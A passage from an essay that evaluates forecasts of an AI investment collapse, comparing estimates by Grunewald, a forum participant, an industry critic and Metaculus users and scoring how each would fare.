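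A further drop of $21 billion in 2023 would have taken investment to half its 2021 peak. Measured from that peak, the halving Grunewald thought unlikely nearly happened in the year he wrote about it. Public interest in chatbots was soaring at the time, which made the reader's distinction relevant. This suggests that 5 percent was too low for a halving of investment, though it may still have been reasonable for a winter that also requires interest to fall.

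In November 2020, a participant in an online forecasting exercise gave a 70 percent probability to another AI winter at some point before machines match people at nearly all valuable mental work. This could easily be consistent with McCluskey's 10 percent, because the exercise allowed decades for the winter to arrive.

A critic of the industry was far more pessimistic in August 2024, estimating at least an 80 percent chance that AI investment would fall greatly and AI companies' shares would crash within five years. Both had to last three months or more. The critic's main reason was that companies were investing over $600 billion a year for little revenue. The critic later raised the estimate to 90 percent, returned it to 80, and lowered it to 40 when technology executives gained influence over the new American government. It went back up to 70 percent during 2025, after Microsoft cancelled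 data-centre deals and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a cheaper competing model.

Such swings within about a year suggest that the critic based the estimate more on the news than on a stable view of how often investment collapses. The critic also never defined a "large" reduction. The forecast runs until August 2029 and has not come true so far, since investment more than doubled in 2025. If investment doesn't collapse, Grunewald's 5 percent will score 0.0025 and the critic's 70 percent will score 0.49. If it does, they will score about 0.90 and 0.09. The comparison isn't quite fair to either forecaster, since a three-month slump could fulfill the critic's forecast without halving a year's total investment.

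In late 2025, Metaculus users expected annual investment in AI companies to grow from $632 billion in 2025 to $1.94 trillion in 2032 (in 2021 dollars), or about 17 percent a year. This forecast, which the site listed beside Anthony's question, had 74 participants. It covered only a few separate years, so investment could fall by half and recover between them without contradicting it.
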